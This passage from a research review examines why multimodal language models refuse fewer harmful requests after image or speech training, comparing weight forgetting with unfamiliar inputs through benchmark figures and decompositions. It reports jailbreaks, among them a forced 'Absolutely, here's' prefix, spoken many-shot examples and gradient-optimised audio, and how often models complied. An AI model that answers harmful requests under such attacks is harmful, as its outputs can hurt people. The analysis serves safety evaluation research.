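I_j, C_j and R_j are the average activations in layer j for the image, its caption and the retrieved text, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term rewards similarity between the image's activations and the caption's. The second rewards image activations that are closer to the caption's than the retrieved text's are.

With a Mistral backbone, this model refused 21.2% of the harmful images on average. LLaVA-1.6 refused 0.9%, and the backbone refused 33.8% when given captions. The model's training included no examples of harmful images paired with refusals. This result is hard to explain with the weight-forgetting account, since Xu and colleagues trained all of the backbone's weights and did nothing to protect the ones responsible for refusals.

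Some of the finished model's refusals may be responses to the retrieved text rather than the image, since the model receives both and the collection included 5,000 harmful texts. To check this, Xu and colleagues trained and ran a version without retrieved text. It still refused more often than LLaVA-1.5, though less often than the full version.

### Measuring the modality gap

The distance between image and text vectors inside a model is its modality gap. If that distance causes the loss of safety, models with a larger gap should be less safe, and Yang and colleagues tested whether they are. They used the modality integration rate, or MIR, which comes from Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*. It treats the image vectors and the text vectors in each layer as two clouds of points and adds up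 the distances between them:

MIR = log Σₖ [‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Sᵥ + Sₜ − 2(SᵥSₜ)^½)]

The sum runs over the layers k. In each layer, μᵥ and μₜ are the centres of the image and text clouds, and Sᵥ and Sₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how each cloud spreads out. Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is large when the clouds are far apart, and the second is large when they differ in shape. Before applying the formula, the researchers rescale each layer so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and they remove outliers.

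Huang and colleagues found that MIR hardly changed when they swapped matching captions for unrelated news text. MIR therefore seems to measure how images in general differ from text in general. In most of the models they examined, the gap between the two was widest in the first few layers and had largely closed by the middle ones.

Yang and colleagues compared the gap in several models with their unsafe rates on HADES. The correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap in the finished models and 0.78 when they measured it after the first training stage, which trains only the projector. They used the finished models' unsafe rates in both cases because a model can't yet follow instructions properly after the first stage. The gaps at the two stages correlated at 0.93.

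The timing of the gap matters more than the exact correlations. The gap is already there when the projector finishes training, and the backbone's weights have not changed at that point, so forgetting can't have caused it.

These numbers come from very few models, however. An appendix lists the gap for five ordinary models: 13B and 7B versions of LLaVA, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and ShareGPT4V. The two versions of each LLaVA size share a projector from the first stage, so the five models have only three different gaps at that point: 3.35 for the 7B models, 2.69 for the 13B models and 2.475 for ShareGPT4V. Even with five independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neither 0.71 nor 0.78 does. The larger LLaVA models also have the smaller gap, and they may be safer for other reasons. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 13B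 model was a little safer than the 7B model on plain text too.

Training quality is a more general confounder. Huang and colleagues designed MIR to predict how well a model performs on ordinary visual tasks, and it did so in their experiments. A model with a small gap may have been trained better overall, which could make it safer even if the gap itself has no effect.

### Narrowing the gap

An experiment that changes only the gap avoids these problems. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the first training stage, a method they call ReGap. The penalty is the average squared distance between every image vector and every text vector in the same training example:

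L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖f_aᵛ − f_bᵗ‖²

The m image vectors f_aᵛ come from the projector and the n text vectors f_bᵗ are word embeddings. Training minimises the usual captioning loss plus α times this penalty, where α now keeps the two terms at a similar size. The backbone stays frozen in this stage, so the penalty changes only the projector.

On HADES prompts with pictures from the web, ReGap reduced the unsafe rate of the LoRA-trained LLaVA from 68.3% to 52.0%. The average unsafe rate over all seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, which closed about 15% of the gap with the text-only Vicuna, whose average was 12.4%. ReGap made almost no difference on FigStep, where the rate went from 59.0% to 58.8%. The average score on ten tests of ordinary ability fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

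The effect was larger in MiniGPT-4, where the average unsafe rate on three versions of HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. But some of MiniGPT-4's training data were missing from the official release, and the resulting model could not follow the instructions in the other tests. In ShareGPT4V, which Yang and colleagues trained on a quarter of the original data, the average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%.

These results support a causal role for the gap, because all three models became safer even though the penalty involves no safety data. MoCa, a different method that Huang and colleagues designed to improve performance by narrowing the gap, also reduced LLaVA's unsafe rate on HADES with web pictures from 68.3% to 50.8%.

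But the gap seems to explain only part of the loss. According to the same appendix, the final gap was 1.85 for what appears to be the ReGap version of LLaVA, 3.81 for the ordinary LoRA version and 2.53 for ShareGPT4V. MIR is a logarithm, so the drop from 3.81 to 1.85 is very large. Yet the model with the smallest gap still answered 52.0% of the HADES prompts with web pictures, compared with 47.2% for ShareGPT4V, when it should have been the safest if the gap were the main cause.

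Which layers the gap is in may also matter. Penalising distance in the first three layers, or in the last one, lowered LLaVA's rate on the same prompts only to about 63%. This fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' view that deeper layers decide whether the model refuses, although Yang and colleagues trained only the projector at this stage and did not test the middle layers alone. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), a more general study of vision-language models, concluded that the modality gap has no single consequence or remedy across tasks.

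### Separation without consequences

Two clusters in a plot don't show that the difference between them affects what the model does. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts speech. Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, but removing the direction that separated them there changed the model's leaning towards refusal by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. Text and images are such different inputs that their activations would probably form separate clusters in any model, safe or not. Later studies look for the differences that do affect refusals, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe images push activations in the refusal direction.

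Speech is a useful comparison because it can carry exactly the same words as a written request. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) apply the out-of-distribution account to speech. They argue that speech models inherit their refusals from safety training on text, and that these refusals are fragile because no one has reinforced them with recordings. *SARSteer* (2025) found something similar inside Qwen2-Audio. Steering the model towards refusal failed when the researchers derived the steering direction from speech, so they derived it from text.

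Models can still refuse most harmful requests in a new kind of input, even if those refusals are fragile. Before any further fine-tuning, the three speech models that Roh and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the spoken AdvBench requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reported that moving plain harmful requests from text to audio did not substantially reduce refusals in current models. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of them in audio, compared with 82.5% in English text. Perhaps safety training carries over more easily to speech than to photographs because the models turn speech into something close to a transcript, whereas a photograph has no equivalent set of words.

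Changes to the weights could also explain the results for images. Liu and colleagues describe their text-only figures as the safety of the backbone, but they obtained them by giving text to LLaVA after its multimodal training. Every column in their table therefore uses the same altered weights, so the comparison shows that the input matters but can't rule out the change in weights as a cause. Nearly every picture in LLaVA's training data came with a helpful answer, which may have made the backbone more likely to comply when the input includes an image. A blank image would then have the same effect, while text-only requests would be much less affected. Models with frozen backbones allow a cleaner test because multimodal training can't have given their backbones this tendency.

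## How the two causes can be told apart

Researchers can separate the two causes only by changing the weights and the input one at a time. Both differ between a text-only backbone and the finished multimodal model, so comparing the two models shows how much safety was lost but not why.

R(weights, input) is the unsafe rate for a given set of weights and kind of input. The weights are either original (from before multimodal training) or retrained. The input is either text alone or text with an image (speech would work the same way). The table shows what each account predicts if its cause acts alone.

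| | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Low on both accounts | Low if forgetting is the cause, high if unfamiliar input is |
| Retrained weights | High if forgetting is the cause, low if unfamiliar input is | High on both accounts |

Both accounts predict a safe backbone and an unsafe finished model, so those two results can't tell them apart. Their predictions differ for the retrained model given only text, which Zong and colleagues measured, and for the original weights given an image, which researchers have rarely measured.

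### Splitting the loss

The total loss is R(retrained, image) − R(original, text). Adding and subtracting R(retrained, text) splits it into two parts:

Total loss = [R(retrained, text) − R(original, text)] + [R(retrained, image) − R(retrained, text)]

The first bracket is the weight effect on text, and the second is the input effect at the retrained weights. This split needs only three of the four rates. But one could just as well change the input first and the weights afterwards:

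Total loss = [R(original, image) − R(original, text)] + [R(retrained, image) − R(original, image)]

The two orders can lead to very different results, as these two invented models show. The models differ only in how the original weights respond to images. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R(original, text) | 5 | 5 |
| R(retrained, text) | 15 | 15 |
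| R(retrained, image) | 65 | 65 |
| R(original, image) | 55 | 10 |
| Weight effect on text | 10 | 10 |
| Input effect at retrained weights | 50 | 50 |
| Input effect at original weights | 50 | 5 |
| Weight effect on images | 10 | 55 |

A researcher who measured only the first three rates would blame the images for most of the loss in both models. That would be right for Model A, where a frozen backbone would have been nearly as unsafe. In Model B, freezing the backbone would have prevented 55 of the 60 points. Keeping images out would have prevented 50 of them, so most of the loss needs both causes together. The interaction measures how far this is so:

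Interaction = R(retrained, image) − R(retrained, text) − R(original, image) + R(original, text)

The interaction is the amount by which retraining the weights increases the input effect. It is 0 for Model A and 45 for Model B. Averaging the two orders would give each cause half of the interaction, but a developer deciding whether to freeze a backbone needs the weight effect on images, which the average does not show.

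The two causes interact. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, training on harmful images raised a misalignment score from near zero, and raised it more on questions with images than on text alone. The model could already process images before this training, so its original weights were easy to test.

Ordinary multimodal training starts from a backbone that can't process images, so measuring R(original, image) requires a model that has learned to accept images while its backbone stayed frozen. LLaVA is in this state between its two training stages, but it can't yet follow instructions properly. A frozen model is also an imperfect comparison because its projector has to do all the adapting, and so may send the backbone different vectors from those the fully trained model receives.

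### Two worked examples

For Llama-2 Chat 7B, Lee and colleagues measured three of the four rates. The unsafe rate on text was 10.4% for the backbone and 54.4% for the multimodal model they built from it. The multimodal model's unsafe rate averaged 96.2% across three tests with images and was at least 96% on each. The total loss of 85.8 points splits almost evenly into a weight effect of 44.0 and an input effect of 41.8.

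The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B have to come from two papers. On AdvBench, Zong and colleagues found unsafe rates of 3.28% for Vicuna and 6.45% for LLaVA, a weight effect of about 3 points. On VLSafe, Liu and colleagues found that adding the photograph raised LLaVA's rate from 1.91% to 61.53%, an input effect of about 60 points. Retraining seems to cause about a twentieth of the loss in LLaVA, compared with half in the other model.

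On the unsafe XSTest questions, Zong and colleagues found a larger rise for Vicuna-7B (17.0 points) than for Llama-2 Chat (13.5). So the contrast may not be because the Llama-2 Chat backbone had more safety training to lose than Vicuna.

A stronger objection comes from Lee and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with Vicuna. The three rates were 11.6%, 58.7% and 97.3%, giving a weight effect of 47.1 points and an input effect of 38.6, much like the result for Llama-2 Chat. They list identical figures for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the same model appears to have lost 3 points to retraining in one comparison and 47 in another. Strongly trained backbones may well have more safety to lose, but these examples are poor evidence for it, because most of the contrast evidently comes from differences between the tests.

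Neither example is a true decomposition. The formula works only if R(retrained, text) has the same value in both brackets, so that it cancels. For LLaVA it is 6.45% in one bracket and 1.91% in the other, because the two papers used different requests and scoring methods. Lee and colleagues used one judge model for all their safety tests, but their image and text tests used different requests.

Their text average also mostly reflects WildJailbreak. With SorryBench alone as the text test, the rates for Llama-2 Chat become 6.5%, 26.2% and 96.2%. The weight effect is then 19.7 points and the input effect is 70.0 points, so the split is no longer even.

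The 100% ceiling also limits how large the input effect can appear. Starting from 54.4%, the unsafe rate could rise by at most 45.6 points, however strongly images affected the model. Log odds, log[R/(1 − R)], have no such ceiling. On that scale, the weight effect in the original example is 2.33 and the input effect is 3.05, so the weight effect is no longer the larger of the two, as it was in percentage points.

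### Confounds

Treating a blank image as text-only input counts part of the input effect as a weight effect. Zhang and colleagues compared blank images with photographs in 22 model settings and found that both shifted the models' readiness to refuse in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.97), so a blank image should be counted as an image. Suppose Model A, with its retrained weights, has an unsafe rate of 58% when given a blank image. Researchers who recorded this as the text-only result would report a weight effect of 53 points and an input effect of 7, when the true figures are 10 and 50.

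The same mistake can hide forgetting in a model that refuses more often when given a picture. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that models safety-trained on VLGuard's images refused nearly half of a set of safe instructions accompanied by a white image, but far fewer of the same instructions given as text alone. Silent recordings pose a similar problem for speech models. In *RedVox* (2026), adding silence or noise to a written request increased harmful responses from the speech model Voxtral by up to 20%.

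An image also makes the input longer, which could affect refusals by itself. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral text of the same length. In 11 of the 15 settings where the blank image had a clear effect, the text didn't reproduce it. In the other four, the text had about as large an effect as the image, or a larger one, so length remains a possible explanation there.

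Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, tried to isolate the effect of the image vectors by replacing each one with the most similar word embedding and leaving the weights unchanged. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 78% to 40% on 100 VLSafe requests, and from 46.04% to 39.25% on SPA-VL, another set of harmful questions with images. This suggests that vectors unlike any word cause part of the input effect. But the replacement sometimes turned offensive images into harmful words, which may have prompted refusals by making the danger explicit.

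Whether the harm appears in the picture or the question matters at least as much. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that varies the two separately. They combined each of 472 harmful aims with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image and printed words. For each condition, they included a harmful question, an unrelated safe question, and a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown.

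InternVL3.5-8B refused 92.3% of the harmful questions without an image and 91.5% with a harmful image, an input effect of less than 1 point. When the question was neutral and only the image was harmful, it refused 57.8%, which would make the input effect about 34 points. But the larger figure partly reflects how well the model recognised what was in the picture, and answering a neutral question isn't necessarily harmful.

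This makes the 96.2% that Lee and colleagues found with images harder to interpret. Two of their three tests, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, can put the harmful content in the picture and leave the text harmless. Removing the picture then also removes the harmful request. A fair text-only version would have to describe the picture or copy out the words printed in it.

The scoring method can even reverse the apparent effect of the input type. Ding and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5-7B with both a judge model and a search for refusal phrases. On AdvBench text requests with an added jailbreak instruction, its unsafe rate was 98.85% by the judge model and 41.73% by the phrase search. On SPA-VL, which includes images, it was 46.04% by the judge model and 72.45% by the phrase search. The image test therefore looks about 53 points safer than the text test under the judge model, but about 31 points less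 safe under the phrase search.

The choice of judge matters less when the requests stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model rescore the replies, it agreed with the first on 95.3% of them, and the two judges' estimates of the blank image's effect were almost perfectly correlated across the 22 settings.

Studies can get different results even when they use the same requests and scoring method. Zong and colleagues reported an unsafe rate of 78.27% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench with the jailbreak instruction. Ding and colleagues used the same instruction and list of refusal phrases and got 41.73%. The reason isn't clear, but an obvious possibility is a difference in the prompt template, which includes the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The 36.5-point gap is about four times the weight effect that Zong and colleagues measured on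 these requests. A backbone and its multimodal version often have different default templates, so the effect of a template change can be mistaken for forgetting.

A backbone that never learned to refuse can't show either effect, because its unsafe rate starts high and stays there. Vicuna-7B comes close to this on the AdvBench requests with the jailbreak instruction, where its unsafe rate could rise by only about 31 points. A small change in such a model is weak evidence of what would happen to a carefully trained one.

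The opposite problem is that a model can be too weak to give a harmful answer, as Yang and colleagues found with MiniGPT-4. Stronger models have a milder form of this problem. *RedVox* classed 9.9% of responses from GPT-realtime-2, a speech model, as "safe-by-accident", meaning that the model misunderstood the request instead of refusing it.

Weakness could distort the results most in the frozen-backbone comparison, because freezing usually makes a model worse at handling images. Suppose Model A's frozen version tries to comply with 55% of harmful requests, but four in five of those replies make no sense. A judge model would record an unsafe rate of 11%, almost the same as Model B's 10%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that freezing had preserved the refusals. A search for refusal phrases would produce the opposite error if the model didn't understand a request at all, because it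 would count the nonsense as a harmful answer. Anyone testing a frozen model therefore has to count nonsense separately from refusals and check that the model can answer harmless questions of the same kind.

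## What happens when the language model's weights are frozen

If multimodal training leaves every backbone weight unchanged, the finished model must answer plain text exactly as the backbone did, as long as both receive the same system prompt and template. The weight effect on text is zero, and the loss of safety is a single difference:

Total loss = R(original, image) − R(original, text)

Freezing the language model's weights rules out overwriting as a cause of lost safety, so models trained this way are the clearest test of the weight-forgetting account. The test only works if the language model already refused harmful text requests and the finished multimodal model understands images well enough to give a harmful answer. Few published models clearly meet both conditions.

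### Frozen backbones with a projector

BLIP-2's Q-Former is a small transformer with 32 learned queries, which are vectors set during training and identical for every picture. The queries attend to the image encoder's output to extract information from it.

BLIP-2's developers trained the Q-Former in two stages. Before attaching a backbone, they trained it to match pictures with captions, to tell true pairs from false ones and to write captions. They then connected it to the frozen backbone through a linear layer and minimised this loss:

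−Σₜ log p(wₜ | q₁, …, q₃₂, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

The w's are the words of the caption, the q's are the 32 projected vectors and θ is the backbone's weights. Training passes gradients back through the backbone but updates only the linear layer and the Q-Former. It thus searches for vectors that make a fixed language model produce the right caption. The developers called these vectors "soft visual prompts" because they condition the model much as a written prompt would.

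BLIP-2 is a poor test of safety because neither of the language models it used had much safety training to lose. Meta trained OPT only to predict text, and Google fine-tuned FlanT5 on a large collection of language tasks. Models that attach the same components to Vicuna or Llama-2-Chat are better tests.

InstructBLIP keeps its language model frozen. It starts from BLIP-2, uses Vicuna 1.1 as one of its backbones, and trains only the Q-Former on instructions about pictures. The Q-Former also reads the user's instruction, so the 32 vectors it produces depend on the request as well as the picture. MiniGPT-4 keeps BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former frozen too, and trains only a single linear layer that connects them to a frozen Vicuna. Its developers later released a version with Llama-2-Chat.

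Zong and colleagues tested ten models, including InstructBLIP, on the VLGuard test set, which has 558 safe images and 442 unsafe ones. Each safe image comes with a harmful request, and each unsafe image comes with an instruction about it. The figures are the percentages of these prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Backbone in multimodal training | Safe image, harmful request | Unsafe image |
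|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Frozen | 92.47 | 92.53 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Frozen | 96.42 | 98.64 |
| Otter | Frozen except for its embeddings | 98.92 | 47.60 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 88.17 | 87.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fully trained | 87.46 | 72.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Fully trained | 80.65 | 55.88 |

The two InstructBLIP models answered more on average across the two columns than any of the other eight models, so freezing the language model's weights did not make them refuse when shown an image.

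It is harder to say whether InstructBLIP lost any safety, because Zong and colleagues did not give Vicuna 1.1 the same requests in text form. The later Vicuna 1.5 refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests. If version 1.1 refused about as often, images raised the unsafe rate by nearly 90 points with no change to the backbone. But the two test sets contain different requests, and VLGuard's are often milder, such as one for personal details about the people in a photograph.

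The scoring probably also exaggerates the figure. Zong and colleagues' phrase search would count a reply such as "a man with a guitar" to the request for personal details as unsafe. InstructBLIP learned from datasets with many very short answers, and it often replies that way. On harmless questions, a judge preferred the 7B model's replies to GPT-4V's only 9.86% of the time, versus 18.82% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Someone would have to read InstructBLIP's replies to find out how many gave real help with something harmful.

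In one cleaner comparison, MiniGPT-4's unsafe rate on HADES fell by nearly half when Yang and colleagues at UCLA added their modality-gap penalty to its projector training. Only the projector differed between the two versions, so the vectors it sends to the frozen language model can evidently change the unsafe rate substantially. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because MiniGPT-4 has trouble following instructions.

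### Gated cross-attention

Flamingo's inserted layers change the activations at the word positions:

y = x + tanh(a) · CrossAttn(x, image)

Here x is the activation at a word's position, and CrossAttn gathers information from the image relevant to that word. The gate, tanh(a), lies between −1 and 1. Training starts with a at 0, so y equals x at first.

The layer can learn even though a starts at 0. The gradient for the weights inside CrossAttn is multiplied by tanh(a), which is 0, so those weights don't change at first. But the gradient for a is multiplied by 1 − tanh²(a), which is 1. The first step therefore opens the gate slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the weights inside CrossAttn can then start to change.

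Without an image, CrossAttn has nothing to gather. But each inserted block in Flamingo also has a gated feed-forward step, which transforms the word's activation without using the image. Once that gate has opened, this step could change activations even for plain text. To guarantee the backbone's original behaviour, the model has to skip the whole inserted block whenever a request has no image, as Llama 3.2 Vision does.

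When there is an image, the frozen layers receive y instead of x. Their weights are unchanged, but safety training never covered word activations with visual information added to them. Gated cross-attention therefore rules out forgetting, while out-of-distribution inputs could still explain the loss of safety. The problem might be milder than with a projector, since the words' own activations are still part of the sum. However, the formula doesn't keep the visual part small, because the output of CrossAttn can grow even when the gate is nearly closed.

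The early models with this design are of little use for testing safety. Flamingo was built on DeepMind's Chinchilla, and IDEFICS, Hugging Face's open reproduction, on Meta's original LLaMA, and neither language model had been trained to refuse. Hugging Face also kept the backbone frozen only in the base versions of IDEFICS, and unfroze all the weights to make the "instruct" versions meant for chat. For its successor, Idefics2, Hugging Face dropped gated cross-attention, put images into the input sequence instead and trained the backbone with LoRA.

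Otter, in the table above, also uses a mostly frozen language model, MPT-7B. Its developers added Flamingo's kind of layer and trained those layers along with MPT-7B's word embeddings. Otter answered 98.92% of the harmful requests that came with safe images. But MPT-7B is a base model without refusal training, so it would probably have answered most of them as text.

### Llama 3.2 Vision

Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, combines gated cross-attention with a language model that had extensive safety training. Meta inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. Meta said it chose this design partly because the design guarantees unchanged performance on text-only tasks.

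Meta developed the method on Llama 3. It first froze the pretrained language model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, and trained the image encoder and the inserted layers on about 6 billion image-text pairs. Meta then replaced the language model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned version, kept them frozen, and trained the encoder and the inserted layers on conversations about images. Later rounds trained the inserted layers to produce the answers that people preferred.

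The inserted layers were trained mostly alongside a language model that had not been taught to refuse anything. Unusually, that model was then swapped for one that had, and the layers had to adjust to it in later rounds of training. If the earlier training made the layers work against refusal, only those later rounds could have corrected this.

Meta says that the released models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback for both helpfulness and safety. Because the language model was frozen, anything the models learned about images from this training must be in the encoder and the inserted layers. Meta had also scanned the training images for child sexual abuse material, removed pictures it considered sexual or violent, and blurred faces. This filtering keeps harmful material out of the answers, but it also gives the inserted layers fewer examples from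 which to learn to recognise danger.

A refusal by Llama 3.2 Vision is therefore ambiguous, because it could come from the frozen backbone or from safety training in the new layers. Compliance with a harmful request would be more informative. Meta's text-only guarantee does not rule out such compliance, and neither does a separate classifier such as *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 Vision to check conversations about images.

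Measured refusals are hard to interpret because a model can also appear safe by failing to follow instructions. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision complied with only 4% of harmful prompts and attributed this partly to conservative training. But it also found that the model failed to follow instructions 76% of the time. If both figures cover the same prompts, at most about 20% of the replies were refusals, and most of the apparent safety came from the failure to follow instructions. InternVL, the model that refused most firmly, gave outright refusals to 36% of prompts.

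There is better evidence that the image vectors matter. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) paired harmful text with safe images and took the image features from different layers of the encoder, rather than from where the model normally gets them. Llama 3.2 Vision's unsafe rate and the toxicity of its replies varied irregularly from one encoder layer to the next. The request and the backbone stayed the same, so the change in image features must have caused the variation. But these features are stranger than anything an ordinary photograph produces, so the experiment shows that refusals can depend on the image vectors but does not show how often this happens in normal use.

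Captions make a better control, because they give the model much of the same information in words. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used them with the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They wrote dilemmas in which acting would sacrifice some people to save others, and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. The model received each dilemma as a short text, as a rendered scene with the text printed in it, or as a written caption of that scene plus its text.

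Given text, the model chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when one life would be saved for every ten lost, and about 0.6 when ten would be saved for every one lost. Captions gave similar results. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. The model could read the printed text almost perfectly, so it probably hadn't missed the numbers.

Llama 3.2 Vision thus kept its judgement on text but lost much of it on pictures of the same dilemmas, as the out-of-distribution account would predict. The images made the model less sensitive to the stakes when weighing lives, but this doesn't show that they also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

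### Frozen speech models

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve speech models on 246 harmful requests, each both typed and read aloud by a synthetic voice. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

Two of the models, Freeze-Omni and DiVA, have frozen backbones, while those of LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio were trained. The table, which gives unsafe rates in percent, also includes an attack that puts up to three harmful questions, already answered, in front of the request. The attack counts as a success if it works with at least one of the numbers of examples tried.

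| Model | Backbone | Plain, typed | Plain, spoken | With examples, typed | With examples, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | Frozen | 9.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| DiVA | Frozen | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Trained | 9.6 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Trained | 6.9 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

On plain requests, speech barely affected the frozen models. Freeze-Omni answered about eight more of the 246 requests when they were spoken, and DiVA about six more, differences small enough to be due to chance. The share Freeze-Omni answered varied at least as much between voices, from 12.2% with a female American voice to 18.3% with an Indian accent. If unfamiliar inputs were enough to disable refusals, both models should have answered many more of the spoken requests.

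LLaMA-Omni lost 49 points when prompts were spoken instead of typed, although its typed rate was about the same as Freeze-Omni's. This looks like the interaction described earlier, in which retraining the backbone mainly reduces safety on the new kind of input. It can't be a general rule, because Qwen2-Audio's backbone was also trained and the model has almost no gap between speech and text. The four models also differ in their backbones and training data.

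The attack with worked examples gives the opposite result for Freeze-Omni. Every typed version failed against its backbone, but the same material read aloud succeeded 98.4% of the time, and 94.3% of the time with a single example. Forgetting can't be responsible because the backbone's weights are frozen, so this is among the largest input effects measured in a frozen model.

The cause is unclear. The typed examples seem to have made the backbone more likely to refuse, since it answered fewer of these requests than of the plain ones, and perhaps the spoken examples lacked whatever triggered this. Or the model may have repeated parts of the harmful answers in the recording, which the judge could have scored as harmful. DiVA, whose backbone is also frozen, was not affected. Evidently, freezing the backbone does not by itself determine how a speech model will behave, and the component in front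 of it matters a great deal.

Foo and Lee tested another frozen model, DeSTA2.5, built on Llama 3.1. It refused 87% of spoken harmful requests. As in Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect of removing the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests depended on where they removed it. The model's leaning towards refusal fell by 0.07 when they removed it where the speech component's output enters the backbone, and by 6.03 at the backbone's layer 20. Refusals of spoken requests therefore seem to depend on the backbone's layers. But DeSTA2.5 also gives its backbone a written transcript of the recording, so the backbone may be responding to the text rather than the speech.

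Meta also kept the language model frozen when it built a speech version of Llama 3. It measured toxic language rather than refusals, and under 1% of safe English recordings led to a toxic reply. This result is reassuring about ordinary use but doesn't show how the model responds to harmful requests.

### A projector as a learned prompt

Freezing the language model's weights rules out forgetting, but it does not show that unfamiliar inputs cause any loss of safety that remains. The projector is still trained, and it may learn to produce outputs that make the language model answer instead of refuse. The loss would then come from what the projector learned rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

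In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) trained projectors that let frozen language models describe three-dimensional objects. They suggest this worked so well because training a projector resembles searching for the best prompt. They did not test refusals, but the analogy extends easily to them.

Suppose the projector's output for an image v is split into two parts:

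P(v) = c + r(v)

The vector c is the average output over all images, and r(v) is the part specific to image v. The backbone receives c with every picture, so c acts like a fixed instruction in the prompt. If every training example pairs a picture with a helpful answer, training will push c towards whatever makes helpful answers more likely. That could include the equivalent of "answer the question fully and do not refuse".

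A text-only chat model asked about a photograph will often apologise and explain that it can't see images. The sample answers never do, so early in training the loss directly penalises any projector output that makes the backbone likely to apologise. Refusals of harmful requests start in the same way. Foo and Lee's list of typical first words includes "I'm", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As". A projector that learned to suppress apologies in general would therefore suppress refusals too. This is conjecture, but it would explain how training on thousands of harmless captions could make a frozen model less safe.

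A prompt can make a model unsafe without changing its weights. Zong and colleagues' jailbreak instruction, which told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", made Vicuna-7B answer most harmful requests. Llama-2-Chat still refused more than nine in ten. If projectors act as learned prompts, the same projector design should weaken Vicuna's safety far more than Llama-2-Chat's.

Input vectors that don't correspond to any typed text can have an even stronger effect. Peng and colleagues tested an attack that uses a model's own gradients to optimise a harmful recording. It raised Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate from 7.3% to 82.9% without changing any weights. The attack is optimised to produce compliance with harmful requests and projector training isn't, so the result shows that inputs alone can cause a change this large, but not that projector training is likely to.

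Some evidence also suggests that models learn a response to the mere presence of a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had trained. The version trained on cleaned data refused only about half as many harmful requests when they came with a blank image. The other version's training data also included pictures paired with refusals, and a blank image raised its refusals from 87.2% to 95.4%. The blank image was equally uninformative to both, so the training must have determined whether it raised or lowered refusals.

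Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain that reversal. But both versions had trained backbones, so the backbone, rather than the projector, could have learned the response. Repeating the experiment with a frozen backbone would show which one did.

The frozen speech models fit the idea fairly well. DiVA's developers trained its speech component to make the backbone respond to a recording as it would to the transcript, so a harmful recording should lead to a refusal if the transcript would. A projector trained only on helpful answers has no such target. Of the four models above, only Qwen2-Audio had a lower spoken unsafe rate than DiVA, and the attack with worked examples never succeeded against DiVA.

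One objection is that training may put little pressure on the projector to suppress refusals. Once the backbone has stopped saying that it can't see images, it rarely refuses harmless questions about photographs, so suppressing refusals further would hardly lower the loss. The projector might also learn to indicate only that an image is visible, which would stop the backbone from saying it can't see but leave other refusals intact. Whether the projector suppresses those too probably depends on how closely the backbone's activations for "I can't see images" resemble those for "I can't help with that".

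### Telling a learned prompt from an unfamiliar input

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the projector has learned to elicit answers, developers could retrain it on pictures paired with refusals and leave the backbone frozen. If the vectors are just unfamiliar, making them more like word embeddings should help even without examples of refusals.

An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by keeping the harmful request and the frozen backbone the same and changing only what comes before the request. The table gives the unsafe rate expected if each explanation alone were correct.

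| What comes before the request | Unfamiliar input | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A caption in words | Low | Low |
| Output of an untrained projector | High | Low |
| Random vectors matched to the trained projector's output in length and spread | High | Low |
| Trained projector's output for a blank image | High | High |
| Output of a projector trained to reproduce the backbone's answers to captions, including its refusals | High | Low |

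Comparing the picture with a written caption tests whether the picture's content raises the unsafe rate. If the caption raises the rate as much as the picture does, neither overwritten weights nor unfamiliar inputs are needed to explain the increase.

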